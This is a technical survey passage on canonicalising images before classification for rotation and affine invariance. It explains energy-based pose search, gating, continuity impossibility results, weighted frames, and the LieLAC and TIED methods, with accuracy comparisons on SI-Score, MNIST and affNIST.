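For a larger test, Lindner and colleagues used the rotation part of SI-Score, a benchmark that pastes cut-out objects onto new backgrounds at various angles. The classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The angle was the only parameter to search, so they tried 17 equally spaced values. One of these is always within about 11 degrees of the correct angle, and a tilt that small does little harm to this kind of classifier.

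Searching with a per-class nearest-neighbour score raised accuracy from 48.0% to 60.7%. Using the logit energy to choose from the same angles left accuracy almost unchanged, so nearly all the gain came from the choice of score. Search with the nearest-neighbour score also clearly beat Inverse Transformation Search and test-time augmentation over sixteen rotations.

Part of the improvement came from keeping the layout of the features, which helps identify the correct orientation by showing, for example, whether the legs are below or above the body. A ResNet-50 normally averages its last feature maps over the whole picture, which discards where each feature occurred. The nearest-neighbour search reached 57.8% with these averages. It reached 60.7% when Lindner and colleagues instead averaged the maps within each region of a 3×3 grid and compressed the result to 4,096 numbers with a random projection.

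SI-Score rotates the object but not the background, whereas the search rotates the whole image. Making the object upright therefore tilts the background, so even the best candidate is not an ordinary photograph. This may make the task harder than correcting for a tilted camera.

The stored features came from a sample of about 86,000 ImageNet training images. Comparing each candidate with them added less than 5% to the running time of the logit energy. The increase is larger for small classifiers. On MNIST, per-class nearest neighbours added 32% to the time and raised the memory for the model and its stored data from 19 to 230 megabytes. Running the classifier repeatedly still takes most of the time, and Lindner and colleagues warn that 60 runs may be too slow for real-time use.

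They call the method zero-shot because it never changes the classifier's weights, but they did tune it. For the handwriting, sketches and shapes, they chose each score's settings, such as the layer and the number of neighbours, by running the search on validation images with the same kinds of transformation as the test images. For SI-Score, they tuned on rotated ImageNet photographs. Someone who doesn't know which transformations to expect couldn't tune the method this way.

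Settings borrowed from ordinary out-of-distribution detection were a poor substitute, because a canonicaliser has to rank versions of a single image rather than separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones across a collection. A score that rates every dog picture as more familiar than every picture of static is a good detector, but it might still rate each dog as most familiar upside down.

### Leaving familiar images alone

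Canonicalising every input lowers accuracy on the ones that didn't need it. An upright digit is already in the pose the classifier was trained on, but an imperfect search may tilt or stretch it. With the best search and score, Lindner and colleagues reached 95.1% accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits and 89.8% on transformed ones. A classifier retrained on distorted digits reached 99.2% on the ordinary ones. On EMNIST, the search reached 64.4% on ordinary images and 56.1% on transformed ones. In each of their datasets, accuracy on untransformed data fell well below that of the classifier alone.

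Two gates limit this damage. If the input's out-of-distribution score is below a threshold, the first gate treats the image as familiar and sends it straight to the classifier without a search. After a search, the second gate keeps the new version only if its score is lower than the input's. This second check is needed because all 60 scattered samples may be worse than the original. An exact search over a whole group would not need it, because the input would be one of the candidates.

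A high threshold preserves almost all the accuracy on ordinary images but misses some transformed ones, while a low threshold approaches the results of canonicalising everything. On MNIST, EMNIST and ModelNet10, Lindner and colleagues found thresholds that kept most of the original accuracy and substantially improved results on transformed data. On the TU Berlin sketches, a gain on one kind of image came with a similar loss on the other. Gating also saves time, since familiar images need only one score instead of a full search.

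The second gate works better on some datasets if it requires a minimum improvement. Lindner and colleagues rescaled the scores by their range on the validation set and accepted a new version only if its score was at least 0.1 lower. This improved the balance on the sketches but lowered the highest accuracy they could reach on transformed sketches. They also needed the margin for more complex images, including those in SI-Score. They add that SI-Score probably makes the first gate look better than it is, because the pasted backgrounds make the images easy to recognise as unusual.

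Gating gives up exact invariance even when the search is perfect. In the earlier example, the upright dog has an energy of 1.2, the upside-down dog 2.0, and the sideways dogs 2.7 and 3.1. With a threshold of 2.2, the program leaves the upright dog as it is and canonicalises both sideways dogs to upright. But the upside-down dog also falls below the threshold, so it reaches the classifier upside down. A required margin can have the same effect by rejecting a correction that lowers the energy only slightly.

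In a preliminary experiment with FoCal, Singhal and colleagues tried a simpler gate that compared the input's energy with the energies of the same image turned 90 degrees in each direction, rather than with a fixed threshold. This distinguished upright images from rotated ones with 95% accuracy after scoring only three images. A relative test has an advantage for images that look unusual in every orientation, such as a photograph of a rare animal. The photograph's energy may be above any reasonable threshold even when it is upright, but turning it on its side should still raise the energy.

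## Continuity, cropping and the pixel grid

A perfect search over a whole group makes a classifier exactly invariant, but the combination can still treat two nearly identical images very differently.

### How a canonicaliser jumps

Suppose the dog is curled up and photographed from directly above, so it looks almost as natural upside down as upright. The upright version has energy 1.20 and the upside-down version 1.21, so the search selects the upright one. If noise too faint to see raises the upright version's energy to 1.22 and leaves the other at 1.21, the search selects the upside-down version instead. If the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for the upright version and 0.2 for the upside-down one, the output falls from 0.9 to 0.2. The output is still invariant to rotation, because all four rotations of the clean picture get 0.9 and all four of the noisy one get 0.2.

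A function is continuous if a small enough change in the input keeps the change in the output as small as one likes. A neural network's class probabilities are normally continuous in the pixel values, although the predicted label has to switch somewhere. Putting a canonicaliser in front of the network can destroy this continuity. *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (Dym, Lawrence and Siegel, 2024) proves that $f \circ h$ is continuous for every continuous classifier $f$ if and only if the canonicaliser $h$ is itself continuous. If $h$ jumps at some image, there is always a continuous classifier that gives 1 on one side of the jump and 0 on the other. The jump is harmless for a particular classifier if its output is the same on both sides, for example if it gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 in both poses.

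Some groups allow a continuous canonical form. For example, subtracting the average brightness from a picture is continuous. However, no choice of energy gives a continuous canonical form for rotations.

### Two rings and the Hopf fibration

Take images that consist of two thin rings around the same centre. Around each ring the brightness rises and falls exactly once, so each ring has a single brightest point. A complex number $z_1$ describes the inner ring: its size is the strength of the brightness wave, and its angle is the direction of the brightest point. Another complex number, $z_2$, describes the outer ring. Rotating the image by an angle $\alpha$ moves both bright points by $\alpha$ and leaves the strengths alone:

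$$(z_1, z_2) \;\to\; (e^{i\alpha} z_1,\; e^{i\alpha} z_2).$$

A canonical form that puts the inner ring's bright point at the top fails when the inner wave is very faint, because a little noise can then move the brightest point to the other side of the ring and turn the whole image, including the strong outer ring. Using the outer ring has the same defect when the outer wave is faint. Counting turns shows that no rule can pass gradually from one ring to the other.

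Suppose a continuous rule exists. We keep both strengths fixed and move the outer bright point once anticlockwise around its ring, relative to the inner one. The image ends as it began, so its canonical form does too. We count the full turns the inner bright point makes in the canonical form during this movement.

- If the outer wave is almost zero, moving it hardly changes the image, so the canonical form hardly changes either. The inner point makes no turns.
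- If the inner wave is almost zero, the same reasoning keeps the outer point nearly still in the canonical form. The outer point still has to gain a full turn on the inner one, so the inner point makes one turn clockwise.

As the strength shifts gradually from the inner ring to the outer one, the number of turns would have to change from zero to one. Under a continuous rule it can't change, because it is always a whole number, so no continuous rule exists.

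This is a standard fact in topology. If the strengths satisfy $|z_1|^2 + |z_2|^2 = 1$, the images form a three-dimensional sphere, $S^3$, and each orbit is a circle within it. The orbits together form an ordinary sphere, $S^2$, and the map that sends each image to its orbit is the Hopf fibration. A continuous canonical form would pick one point from each circle, with no jumps between neighbouring circles. Topologists call such a choice a continuous section, and the Hopf fibration has none.

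Dym and colleagues prove this for pairs of points in the plane, which rotate by the same formula as the two waves. Rotating a two-ring image gives another two-ring image, so a continuous canonicaliser for a larger collection that includes all the two-ring images would also work on them alone. Therefore, no continuous canonicaliser for rotations exists on any such collection.

### The general results

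The main theorems of Dym and colleagues concern compact groups, such as rotations and reorderings, that act linearly on lists of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions. They also cover translations, which aren't compact but are easy to handle. The last column gives the smallest ordinary frame (one that averages with equal weights) that keeps every continuous classifier continuous.

| Group | Condition | Continuous canonical form | Smallest frame |
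|---|---|---|---|
| Translations | any $n$ and $d$ | yes | 1 |
| Reorderings of the points | $n, d \geq 2$ | no | all $n!$ |
| Rotations, SO($d$) | $n \geq d \geq 2$ | no | no finite size is enough (proved for $d = 2$) |
| Rotations and reflections, O($d$) | $n > d \geq 1$ | no | more than 1 |

The conditions for rotations are sharp, because a continuous canonical form does exist for fewer than $d$ points, or for at most $d$ if the group includes reflections. For rotations in the plane, no finite frame is enough either. The proof extends the counting of turns to the product of the frame's $N$ rotations, which would have to make no turns at one extreme and $N$ at the other. Dym and colleagues conjecture that the same holds in higher dimensions.

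Another theorem covers any finite group acting continuously on a metric space. If any input with a trivial stabiliser can change gradually into any other such input without becoming symmetric on the way, then the only frame that preserves continuity on these inputs is the whole group.

Quarter-turns of pixel images meet this condition. An image with any symmetry under quarter-turns must look the same after a half-turn, so every pixel must match the one opposite it. Even a 2×2 grid has two such pairs, which is enough to let one asymmetric image change continuously into another without passing through a symmetric one.

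In the proof for a single canonical form, the upright dog $x$ changes gradually into the sideways dog $r \cdot x$ without passing through a symmetric image. The four rotated versions of each image along the way are all different, so if $c$ switched from one rotation to another, the canonical form would jump. A continuous canonicaliser must therefore choose the same rotation for both dogs, $c(r \cdot x) = c(x)$, but equivariance requires a different one, $c(r \cdot x) = r\,c(x)$. So every such canonicaliser for quarter-turns jumps somewhere between the two dogs, whether it uses an energy or a trained network.

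These theorems don't establish how often a jump matters. Dym and colleagues tested a canonicaliser for three-dimensional point clouds, which they trained with the published code of Kaba, Mondal and colleagues. They compared pairs of inputs near a degenerate cloud, whose points all lie in one direction, with pairs near an ordinary cloud. The canonicaliser's outputs differed by 111% of their size on average near the degenerate cloud, and by 0.002% near the ordinary one. The classifier's outputs differed by 4.1% and 0.09% respectively, so the classifier greatly reduced the jump. Degenerate clouds are rare, and although the experiment shows that trained canonicalisers do jump, it doesn't show that the jumps often change a label.

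### Weighted frames

Dym and colleagues restore continuity by averaging over several forms with unequal weights. A weighted frame assigns each input $x$ a set of weights $w_g(x)$ that add up to 1, and the output is

$$\sum_g w_g(x)\, f(g^{-1} \cdot x).$$

When the input is transformed, the weights must transform with it, as an ordinary frame does, and they must also vary continuously with the input. On symmetric inputs, both conditions need to hold only up to the stabiliser, which avoids the wasted runs described earlier. Dym and colleagues call a weighted frame that meets these conditions robust, and prove that only robust frames give invariant and continuous outputs for every continuous classifier.

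For the two-ring images, the program can use both forms, one with the inner bright point at the top and one with the outer bright point there. Their weights are $|z_1|/(|z_1|+|z_2|)$ and $|z_2|/(|z_1|+|z_2|)$, respectively. As the inner wave fades, its direction becomes erratic, but the weight of the form that depends on that direction falls to zero.

A similar rule works for the curled-up dog. The program keeps every candidate whose energy is within 0.1 of the lowest and weights each by how far inside that margin it lies. Before the noise, the upright and upside-down versions have weights of 0.10 and 0.09, or 53% and 47% after scaling. The noise swaps the two weights, so the probability of "dog" moves from 0.57 to 0.53. With the ordinary search, it dropped from 0.9 to 0.2. If only one candidate is within the margin, the classifier still runs only once.

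The example also shows that averaging can reduce accuracy, since including a bad pose lowered the clean picture's probability from 0.9. Averaging takes more computation too. For $n$ points in the plane, the construction of Dym and colleagues uses up to $n$ forms. In three dimensions it uses up to $n(n-1)$, which is more than a million for a cloud of 1,024 points. A program can sample the forms at random instead, but then the output varies from run to run.

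They tested sampling on handwritten digits, each converted to a list of 100 points in random order. The group consisted of reorderings of the points, not rotations. Sorting the points from left to right, a discontinuous canonical form, gave 85.6% accuracy. The better of two weighted frames gave 74.2% with one sample, 85.9% with five and 88.7% with 25. Continuity seems to have added about three points here, but it required 25 times as many classifier runs.

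Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2024), in *Lie Algebra Canonicalization*, extend weighted frames to non-compact groups, which include the affine group.

### A separate pose for each class

Lin and Levie (2025), in *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks*, keep a single form but let it depend on the classifier and the class. To decide whether a picture shows a horse, their program turns it to the angle at which it looks most like a horse to the network. It does the same for every other class and compares the best scores. If $f_d$ is the score for class $d$, the new score is

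$$F_d(x) = \max_{g \in G} f_d(g^{-1} \cdot x).$$

This is invariant for the same reason as an energy search, but it is also continuous. Let $x'$ be so close to $x$ that $f_d$ changes by less than $\epsilon$ at every rotation. Then the maximum also changes by less than $\epsilon$, even if a different rotation now attains it. An energy search passes on the position of the best candidate, which can jump, whereas this method passes on only the maximum score. When one pose overtakes another as the best for "dog", their scores are equal at the crossover, so the output doesn't jump. The impossibility theorems don't apply, because they concern a canonical form that depends on the image alone.

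Lin and Levie list as a limitation that their method has to solve $D$ maximisation problems for each input, where $D$ is the number of classes. If it only tried a fixed list of angles, one run per angle would give the scores for all classes at once. But they refine the best angle by gradient steps, which takes a separate search for each class, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

With a frozen classifier, the method changes the scores more than the labels. It picks the class with the highest score in any pose, so an ordinary energy search for the highest score of any class would select the same pose and return the same label. The method therefore shares the weaknesses of confidence scores described in the previous section. Lin and Levie mostly train the network with the search in place, so that training can lower each class's score on every pose of the other classes' images.

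Their one experiment on ordinary pictures used crops instead of rotations. They took a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, froze everything but the final classifier, and had the program choose, for each class, the crop with the highest score. Accuracy rose from 72.1% to 74.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.9% to 60.4% on CIFAR-100. Crops have no inverses, so they don't form a group, and these results are only weak evidence about invariance to rotation.

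The evidence on rotation comes from three-dimensional shapes in 40 classes, rotated at random in training and testing. With PointNet, a standard network, the method scored 81.1%, against 79.7% for a learned canonicaliser and 77.2% for an equivariant version of the network. With DGCNN, a stronger network, the figures were 91.6%, 90.0% and 90.2%. The method differs from the alternatives in more than continuity, so the gains can't be attributed to continuity alone.

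Lin and Levie offer only theory for rotated photographs. They show that the continuity proof still holds when the program rounds a rotated image to a pixel grid because, unlike the proof of invariance, it doesn't use inverses.

### Why pixels break the exact action

Rotations other than quarter-turns need interpolation, and undoing them doesn't restore the original pixels. The same happens in one dimension when a row of five pixels with values 0, 0, 100, 0, 0 is shifted half a pixel to the right. If each new pixel is the average of its two nearest neighbours, the result is 0, 0, 50, 50, 0. Shifting it back gives 0, 25, 50, 25, 0. The spot is back in place, but half its brightness has spread to the neighbouring pixels, which the invariance proof assumes can't happen.

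Interpolation can also bias the search. Of eight evenly spaced rotations, four are multiples of 90 degrees and leave the pixel values unchanged, while the other four blur the image. If the energy is lower for sharp images, the search may select one of the first four for that reason alone.

Cropping does more damage. Rotating a square picture by 45 degrees inside a frame of the same size cuts off about 17% of its area at the corners, and rotating it back doesn't recover them. The classifier therefore receives an upright picture of a dog with the corners missing, whereas it would receive the whole picture if the input had been upright to begin with. This explains the loss of about two points in the first section's ImageNet control.

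The program must also fill the corners that rotation leaves empty. If it leaves them black, a canonicaliser trained on rotated pictures can read the angle from the black triangles instead of the object. It then fails on photographs taken with a tilted camera, which have no such triangles. Repeating or mirroring the edge pixels hides the boundary but adds content that was not in the scene. Masking every picture to the largest disc that fits inside the frame treats all angles alike, but removes about 21% of every picture, including the upright ones.

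Using a finite list of angles also adds error. With $K$ equally spaced candidates, the nearest one can differ from the correct angle by up to $180/K$ degrees.

| Candidates | Largest remaining error |
|---|---|
| 4 | 45° |
| 8 | 22.5° |
| 16 | 11.25° |
| 64 | 2.8° |

The exact guarantee covers only rotations on the list, as with averaging over a fixed set of angles. The list also makes the canonical form of every picture jump as the picture rotates. For example, when a camera pointed at a dog tilts past 22.5 degrees, the best correction on the list changes, and the dog in the canonical form switches from leaning 22.5 degrees one way to leaning 22.5 degrees the other.

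The effect of the leftover tilt depends on the classifier. An ideal search over eight angles would leave tilts of up to 22.5 degrees. This would presumably lower the accuracy of Rahman and colleagues' ImageNet ViT by between three and four points, based on the accuracies they measured for smaller and larger tilts. Mondal and colleagues tested their canonicaliser only at the eight angles it could undo, so their averages don't include this loss.

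### Invariance error

Rahman and colleagues measure the combined effect of these departures from exact invariance. Let $F(x)$ be the list of class probabilities for an image. The invariance error is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,g}\; \mathrm{KL}\big[F(x)\,\|\,F(g \cdot x)\big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,q] = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

averaged over test images and random transformations. It is zero if the probabilities never change. If a rotation changes the probabilities of "dog" and "cat" from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, that image contributes 0.04. If it changes them to 0.2 and 0.8, the contribution is 1.15.

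The table gives their measurements in hundredths, for random rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction. Each cell shows the result for the classifier alone, then for the classifier with a trained canonicaliser in front.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 7.21 / 10.97 | 23.81 / 24.55 | 0.36 / 0.15 |
| DINOv2 | 8.16 / 5.58 | 43.02 / 20.86 | 0.13 / 0.07 |
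| ResNet-50 | 27.29 / 10.32 | 59.36 / 19.07 | 0.24 / 0.24 |

An exact canonicaliser would have zero error in every case. This one lowered the error in six of the nine cases, left it unchanged in one and raised it in two. The figures are best compared within a dataset. For example, the ViT's error is far smaller on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, although rotation reduced its accuracy more on ImageNet.

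The canonicaliser chose from a discrete set of rotations, so it could leave some rotation uncorrected. This probably contributed to the remaining error, along with the missing corners. The measurements don't separate the two causes.

Wrong predictions of the angle can matter more than either. For segmentation, Rahman and colleagues compared the outlines pixel by pixel and left out the pixels that rotation had pushed out of the frame. The canonicaliser still raised the equivariance error from 4.06 to 44.93 hundredths with DINOv2, and from 11.03 to 24.82 with SegFormer, a transformer built for segmentation. Rahman and colleagues found the canonicaliser couldn't predict the rotation effectively.

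Because invariance error is an average, it can hide the jumps described at the start of this section. If one image in a hundred flips from a probability of 0.9 to 0.2 and the rest don't change, the error is about 0.011. A classifier whose probabilities all drift by a few hundredths, without changing any labels, can have the same error.

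## The full affine group

Moving from rotations to all affine transformations raises the number of parameters from one to six. It also adds transformations that can be arbitrarily large, which are a more fundamental problem than the extra parameters.

### A larger and unbounded search

With 17 values for each parameter, an exhaustive search scores 17 images for rotations and $17^6 = 24{,}137{,}569$ for affine maps. At a thousand images per second, one affine search would take almost seven hours, and the rotation angles it tried would still be about 21 degrees apart. Practical methods therefore use the gradient of the energy or, like Inverse Transformation Search, choose one type of transformation at a time.

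Rotation angles repeat after a full turn, whereas scale factors, shears and shifts can grow without limit. The rotations therefore form a compact group, while the affine group is non-compact. A compact group has a uniform probability distribution, but the affine group has none, as scaling alone shows. Doubling turns the scale factors between 1 and 2 into those between 2 and 4, so a uniform distribution would have to give both ranges the same probability. The same applies to the ranges from 4 to 8, from 8 to 16 and so on, and infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to 1.

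A classifier therefore can't be averaged uniformly over all affine maps, and a "random affine transformation" is undefined until someone chooses a distribution. Most experiments use affNIST, a set of distorted MNIST digits in frames of 40×40 pixels. The dataset's page, *affNIST* (2013), lists rotations of up to 20 degrees and shears of up to 0.2 in either direction, with vertical and horizontal scale factors between 0.8 and 1.2. The digit can shift anywhere in the frame as long as no ink falls outside it. Like other bounded ranges, these don't form a group. Scores on affNIST are therefore evidence about moderate distortions combined with large shifts.

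### Energies without a minimum

An energy may have no lowest value on the orbit of an image. Shumaylov and colleagues give an example in which the input is a point in the plane, the group multiplies it by any positive number, and the energy is the squared distance from the origin. The orbit of the point (3, 4) is the ray from the origin through it. The point itself has energy 25, halving its distance gives 6.25, and halving it again gives about 1.56. The energy can get as close to zero as one likes but never reaches it, because multiplying by zero has no inverse and so isn't in the group.

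They solve this by adding to each orbit its limit points, here the origin, and minimising over the enlarged set. They prove that if the energy grows without limit far from the origin, a minimum always exists and every member of the orbit has the same set of minimisers. But the origin is a limit point of every ray, so in this example all inputs get the same canonical form.

For images, the corresponding limit is a blank picture, which every digit approaches as it shrinks. If the blank picture has lower energy than any digit, the canonicaliser replaces every digit with the blank picture and becomes the useless blank-square function from the section on the guarantee. In a finite frame, a large enough shift also produces a blank picture by pushing the digit out of view.

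The energy must therefore rise again before the picture becomes empty. In the example with points, the energy $(|x| - 1)^2$ has a minimum at distance 1 on every ray, and points in different directions keep different canonical forms.

### Transformations that one exponential can't reach

Search methods for continuous groups usually work with small changes. A 2×2 matrix $X$ can describe a direction of change, such as "turn anticlockwise" or "stretch vertically", and these directions together make up the group's Lie algebra. The matrix exponential

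$$e^X = I + X + \tfrac{1}{2}X^2 + \tfrac{1}{6}X^3 + \cdots$$

gives the transformation that results from following a direction steadily for one unit of time. For example,

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\theta \\ \theta & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

gives a rotation by $\theta$, and the diagonal matrix with entries 0 and $\ln 2$ gives a vertical stretch by 2.

It would be convenient to write every linear map as $e^X$ and search over the four entries of $X$, which can take any values. For rotations this works, but for general linear maps it misses some. Consider

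$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is a half-turn combined with a vertical stretch by 2. Suppose $A = e^X$ for some real matrix $X$. Every matrix commutes with its own exponential, so $XA = AX$. Comparing the entries off the diagonal gives $-2X_{12} = -X_{12}$ and $-X_{21} = -2X_{21}$, so both are zero and $X$ is diagonal. But the exponential of a real diagonal matrix has positive entries on its diagonal, and those of $A$ are negative.

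Two exponentials are enough. Mironenco and Forré (2023), in *Lie Group Decompositions for Equivariant Neural Networks*, use the polar decomposition, a standard result that splits every linear map with positive determinant into a rotation $R$ followed by a stretch $P$ along two perpendicular axes:

$$A = PR, \qquad P = \sqrt{AA^{\mathsf T}}, \qquad R = P^{-1}A.$$

Both factors are exponentials, and the split is unique. For the matrix above, $P$ is the vertical stretch and $R$ is the half-turn. The factors still cannot produce a reflection, because an exponential always has a positive determinant. A program that allows for reflections must also search from the mirrored image.

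### Shapes that become the same

An affine map of the plane has six parameters, and fixing where it sends three points gives six equations. If the three points don't lie on a line, exactly one affine map sends them to any given three points that also don't lie on a line. All triangles therefore belong to a single orbit, so an affine-invariant classifier can't distinguish an equilateral triangle from a long thin one.

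Parallelograms also share an orbit. Three corners of a parallelogram determine the fourth, $D = A + C - B$, and affine maps preserve this relation, so an affine map that sends three corners of a square to the corresponding corners of a parallelogram also matches their fourth corners. A classifier that is invariant to all affine maps therefore cannot tell squares from diamonds or rectangles, or circles from ellipses.

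Requiring exact invariance only to slight distortions doesn't avoid this, because slight distortions combine into large ones, just as three turns of 60 degrees make a half-turn. Kim and colleagues recall a standard theorem that every member of a connected group is a finite product of members close to the identity. Exact invariance to all small affine transformations therefore implies exact invariance to all large ones that don't involve a reflection.

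### Moment normalisation

For some images, an old calculation removes five of the six parameters without any search. It treats ink as mass. Let $\mu$ be the average position of the ink and $\Sigma$ its covariance matrix, which records how far the ink spreads in each direction. An affine map $p \to Ap + b$ changes them in a simple way:

$$\mu \to A\mu + b, \qquad \Sigma \to A\,\Sigma A^{\mathsf T}.$$

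The program moves $\mu$ to the centre of the frame, which fixes the two shifts. It then applies $\Sigma^{-1/2}$. This step, called whitening, makes the spread equal in every direction and fixes three more parameters.

Take a round blob whose covariance is the identity matrix, and shear it:

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = SS^{\mathsf T} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1/2} = \frac{1}{\sqrt5}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

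Applying the whitening matrix to the sheared blob gives

$$\Sigma^{-1/2} S = \frac{1}{\sqrt5}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is a clockwise rotation of about 26.6 degrees. The shear has gone, and only a rotation is left. On a plain blob nobody would notice it, but a digit with the same covariance would end up tilted. This is the polar decomposition again: whitening undoes $P$ and leaves $R$. The remaining search covers rotations alone (and perhaps a reflection), so 17 candidates do the work of 24 million. The problem of missing minima goes away too, because any continuous energy has a minimum on a circle of angles.

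A milder form of canonicalisation dates back to MNIST. *MNIST doc* reports that some early experiments used "deskewed" digits. The program found each digit's axis closest to the vertical and shifted the rows of pixels sideways until that axis was vertical.

Whitening can put an image into a pose the base classifier wasn't trained on. For example, it stretches a handwritten 1 sideways until the stroke spreads as far horizontally as vertically, unlike any ordinary 1. The classifier would have to be trained on whitened digits, or the program would have to restore a typical digit shape afterwards.

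Backgrounds do more harm, because the calculation includes their pixels as well as the object's. If a dog accounts for a tenth of the brightness in a photograph, moving it by ten pixels moves the average position by about one, so centring the picture corrects only a tenth of the shift. Separating the dog from its background would help, but that already requires recognising much of the dog.

The method fails under occlusion, even on a black background. Suppose something covers the left half of a uniform disc. The visible half is only about half as spread out horizontally as vertically, so whitening stretches it to nearly twice its width, although the disc was never distorted. With an energy based on what objects look like, the program could in principle recognise the half-hidden disc and leave its proportions alone.

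### LieLAC

Shumaylov and colleagues search for such a correction with a method called LieLAC (Lie algebra canonicalisation). For digits, its energy comes from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress images into a few numbers and rebuild them. The VAE provides a lower bound on the logarithm of an image's probability, and the energy is the negative of that bound.

This energy guides the search well near ordinary digits, but it can be almost flat for badly distorted ones, leaving the search no slope to follow. Shumaylov and colleagues therefore add a second network, trained to separate real digits from partly transformed ones. The classifier's weights stay fixed, but the energy is trained on examples of the distortions it must undo.

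The search then works as follows:

1. The program picks several starting transformations $g$.
2. For each, it undoes $g$ on the image and computes the energy.
3. It works out how the energy would change if $g$ moved slightly in each direction $v$ of the Lie algebra.
4. It takes a step $\eta$ in the direction that lowers the energy fastest.
5. After a fixed number of steps, it keeps the result with the lowest energy.

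In symbols, the step is

$$g \;\leftarrow\; g\,\exp\!\Big(-\eta\, \nabla_v E\big((g\,e^{v})^{-1} \cdot x\big)\Big|_{v=0}\Big).$$

Changing the matrix entries of $g$ directly could make its determinant zero, and $g$ would then squash the picture into a line, which can't be undone. Multiplying $g$ by an exponential keeps it in the group, because an exponential always has an inverse. The program multiplies many exponentials together, so it can also reach maps that no single exponential gives, such as the stretched half-turn.

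The search needs several starting points because it can get stuck in a local minimum. Even a bowl-shaped energy can have several local minima along an orbit, because orbits are curved. Shumaylov and colleagues illustrate this with points in the plane under rotation, where each orbit is a circle.

In the LieLAC paper's own test, an ordinary convolutional classifier scored 98.5% on upright MNIST digits and 62.9% on affNIST. When LieLAC canonicalised the inputs first, the classifier scored 97.9% on MNIST and 97.2% on affNIST.

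### TIED

Kim and colleagues replace the descent with random sampling. Their method, Transformation-Inverting Energy Diffusion (TIED), gives every possible correction a probability that depends on its energy:

$$p(g \mid x) \;\propto\; e^{-E(g^{-1} \cdot x)}.$$

A correction with energy 1 is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as one with energy 3. The exact formula also has a factor for changes of volume, which Kim and colleagues drop because it makes little difference. Adding the same amount to the energy of every version of an image doesn't change these probabilities, so the energy only has to rank versions of the same image correctly, not compare an image of a 3 with an image of an 8.

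Drawing samples from this distribution is hard because a neural network's energy is rugged. TIED borrows its solution from diffusion models, the noise-removing image generators described earlier, but it adds noise to the transformation and leaves the pixels alone. Heavy noise blurs the energy so that only its broad valleys remain. The program starts with the blurred version and gradually sharpens it:

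1. It draws a random transformation $g$ from strong noise.
2. It draws a few random perturbations $w_1, \dots, w_N$, whose size matches the current noise level.
3. It computes the energy at each perturbed transformation $g w_i^{-1}$ and combines the slopes there into an average, in which low energies count for more.
4. It moves $g$ along the averaged slope and adds a little fresh noise.
5. It lowers the noise level and repeats from step 2.

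The direction of the move is

$$s = \nabla_v \log \sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp\!\big(-E(g\,e^{v} w_i^{-1}) - \log \lambda(w_i)\big)\Big|_{v=0},$$

where $E(g)$ is short for the energy of $g^{-1} \cdot x$, and $\lambda$ corrects for the way volumes in the group change when one inverts its members. With $\lambda$ set aside, two perturbations with energies 1 and 3 get weights of 88% and 12%. The update is then $g \leftarrow g \exp(\gamma^2 s\,\Delta t + \gamma z)$, with noise level $\gamma$, step size $\Delta t$ and random $z$.

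For affine maps, Kim and colleagues lowered the noise level from 1 to 0.1 over 50 steps. They ran the procedure 64 times for each image and kept the result with the lowest energy.

Gradual cooling makes the method much more accurate. With the classifier's own logits as the energy, this schedule reached 82.63% accuracy on affNIST, compared with 60.00% when the noise stayed at its highest level and 59.80% when it stayed at its lowest. Accuracy also depends on the maximum noise level, falling to 77.97% when the schedule started from 2 instead of 1, and to 79.74% when it started from 0.5. A user has to match the noise to the size of the expected distortions, much as other methods need a search range.

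Because TIED is random, it can return different canonical forms for the same input. Kim and colleagues prove a corresponding guarantee that, for any energy, all members of an orbit have the same probability distribution over canonical forms. Keeping the lowest-energy sample preserves this property. The proof assumes perfect sampling, but the program draws its starting points around the identity for every input. On a compact group, enough noise would make the starting point uniform and remove this bias towards the identity. The affine group has no uniform distribution, so an extremely distorted digit starts further from its correction than a mildly distorted one.

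### Results on affine digits

Kim and colleagues compared the methods on 10,000 affNIST images. The classifier was the ResNet18 from the first section, which scored 99.35% on ordinary digits. Each method used both the trained energy of Shumaylov and colleagues and the classifier's own logit energy. FoCal here means only its Bayesian optimisation, without CLIP or Stable Diffusion. Langevin sampling follows the slope of the energy and adds random noise, but doesn't blur it.

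| Method | Accuracy, trained energy (%) | Accuracy, classifier's energy (%) | Running time, trained energy | Running time, classifier's energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 55.48 | 55.48 | – | – |
| Inverse Transformation Search | 45.97 | 67.18 | 13 min | 12 min |
| FoCal | 86.38 | 66.97 | 7 h | 7 h |
| Langevin sampling | 74.72 | 53.98 | 90 min | 65 min |
| LieLAC | 94.38 | 73.79 | 75 min | 30 min |
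| TIED | 96.95 | 82.64 | 50 min | 37 min |

TIED is the most accurate method with either energy, but its accuracy differs by 14 points between the two, and LieLAC's by more than 20. Only the version that uses the classifier's own energy needs no extra training, and its accuracy is still almost 17 points lower than the accuracy on ordinary digits.

More computation does little to close that gap. When Kim and colleagues used the classifier's energy and raised the number of steps from 50 to 100 and the number of perturbations from 2 to 10, computation increased tenfold but accuracy rose only from 82.63% to 83.78%. Lindner and colleagues had already found, using other search methods, that beyond a certain point the energy limits accuracy more than the search does.

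TIED's lead over LieLAC is less secure than it looks in the table. Shumaylov and colleagues reported 97.2% for LieLAC on affNIST, higher than TIED's score here. They used a different classifier that did better on affNIST even on its own (62.9%, against 55.48%), so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But the two LieLAC results differ by about as much as TIED and LieLAC do in the table. On homographies with the trained energy, Kim and colleagues found that the two methods scored almost the same, at 97.43% and 97.39%.

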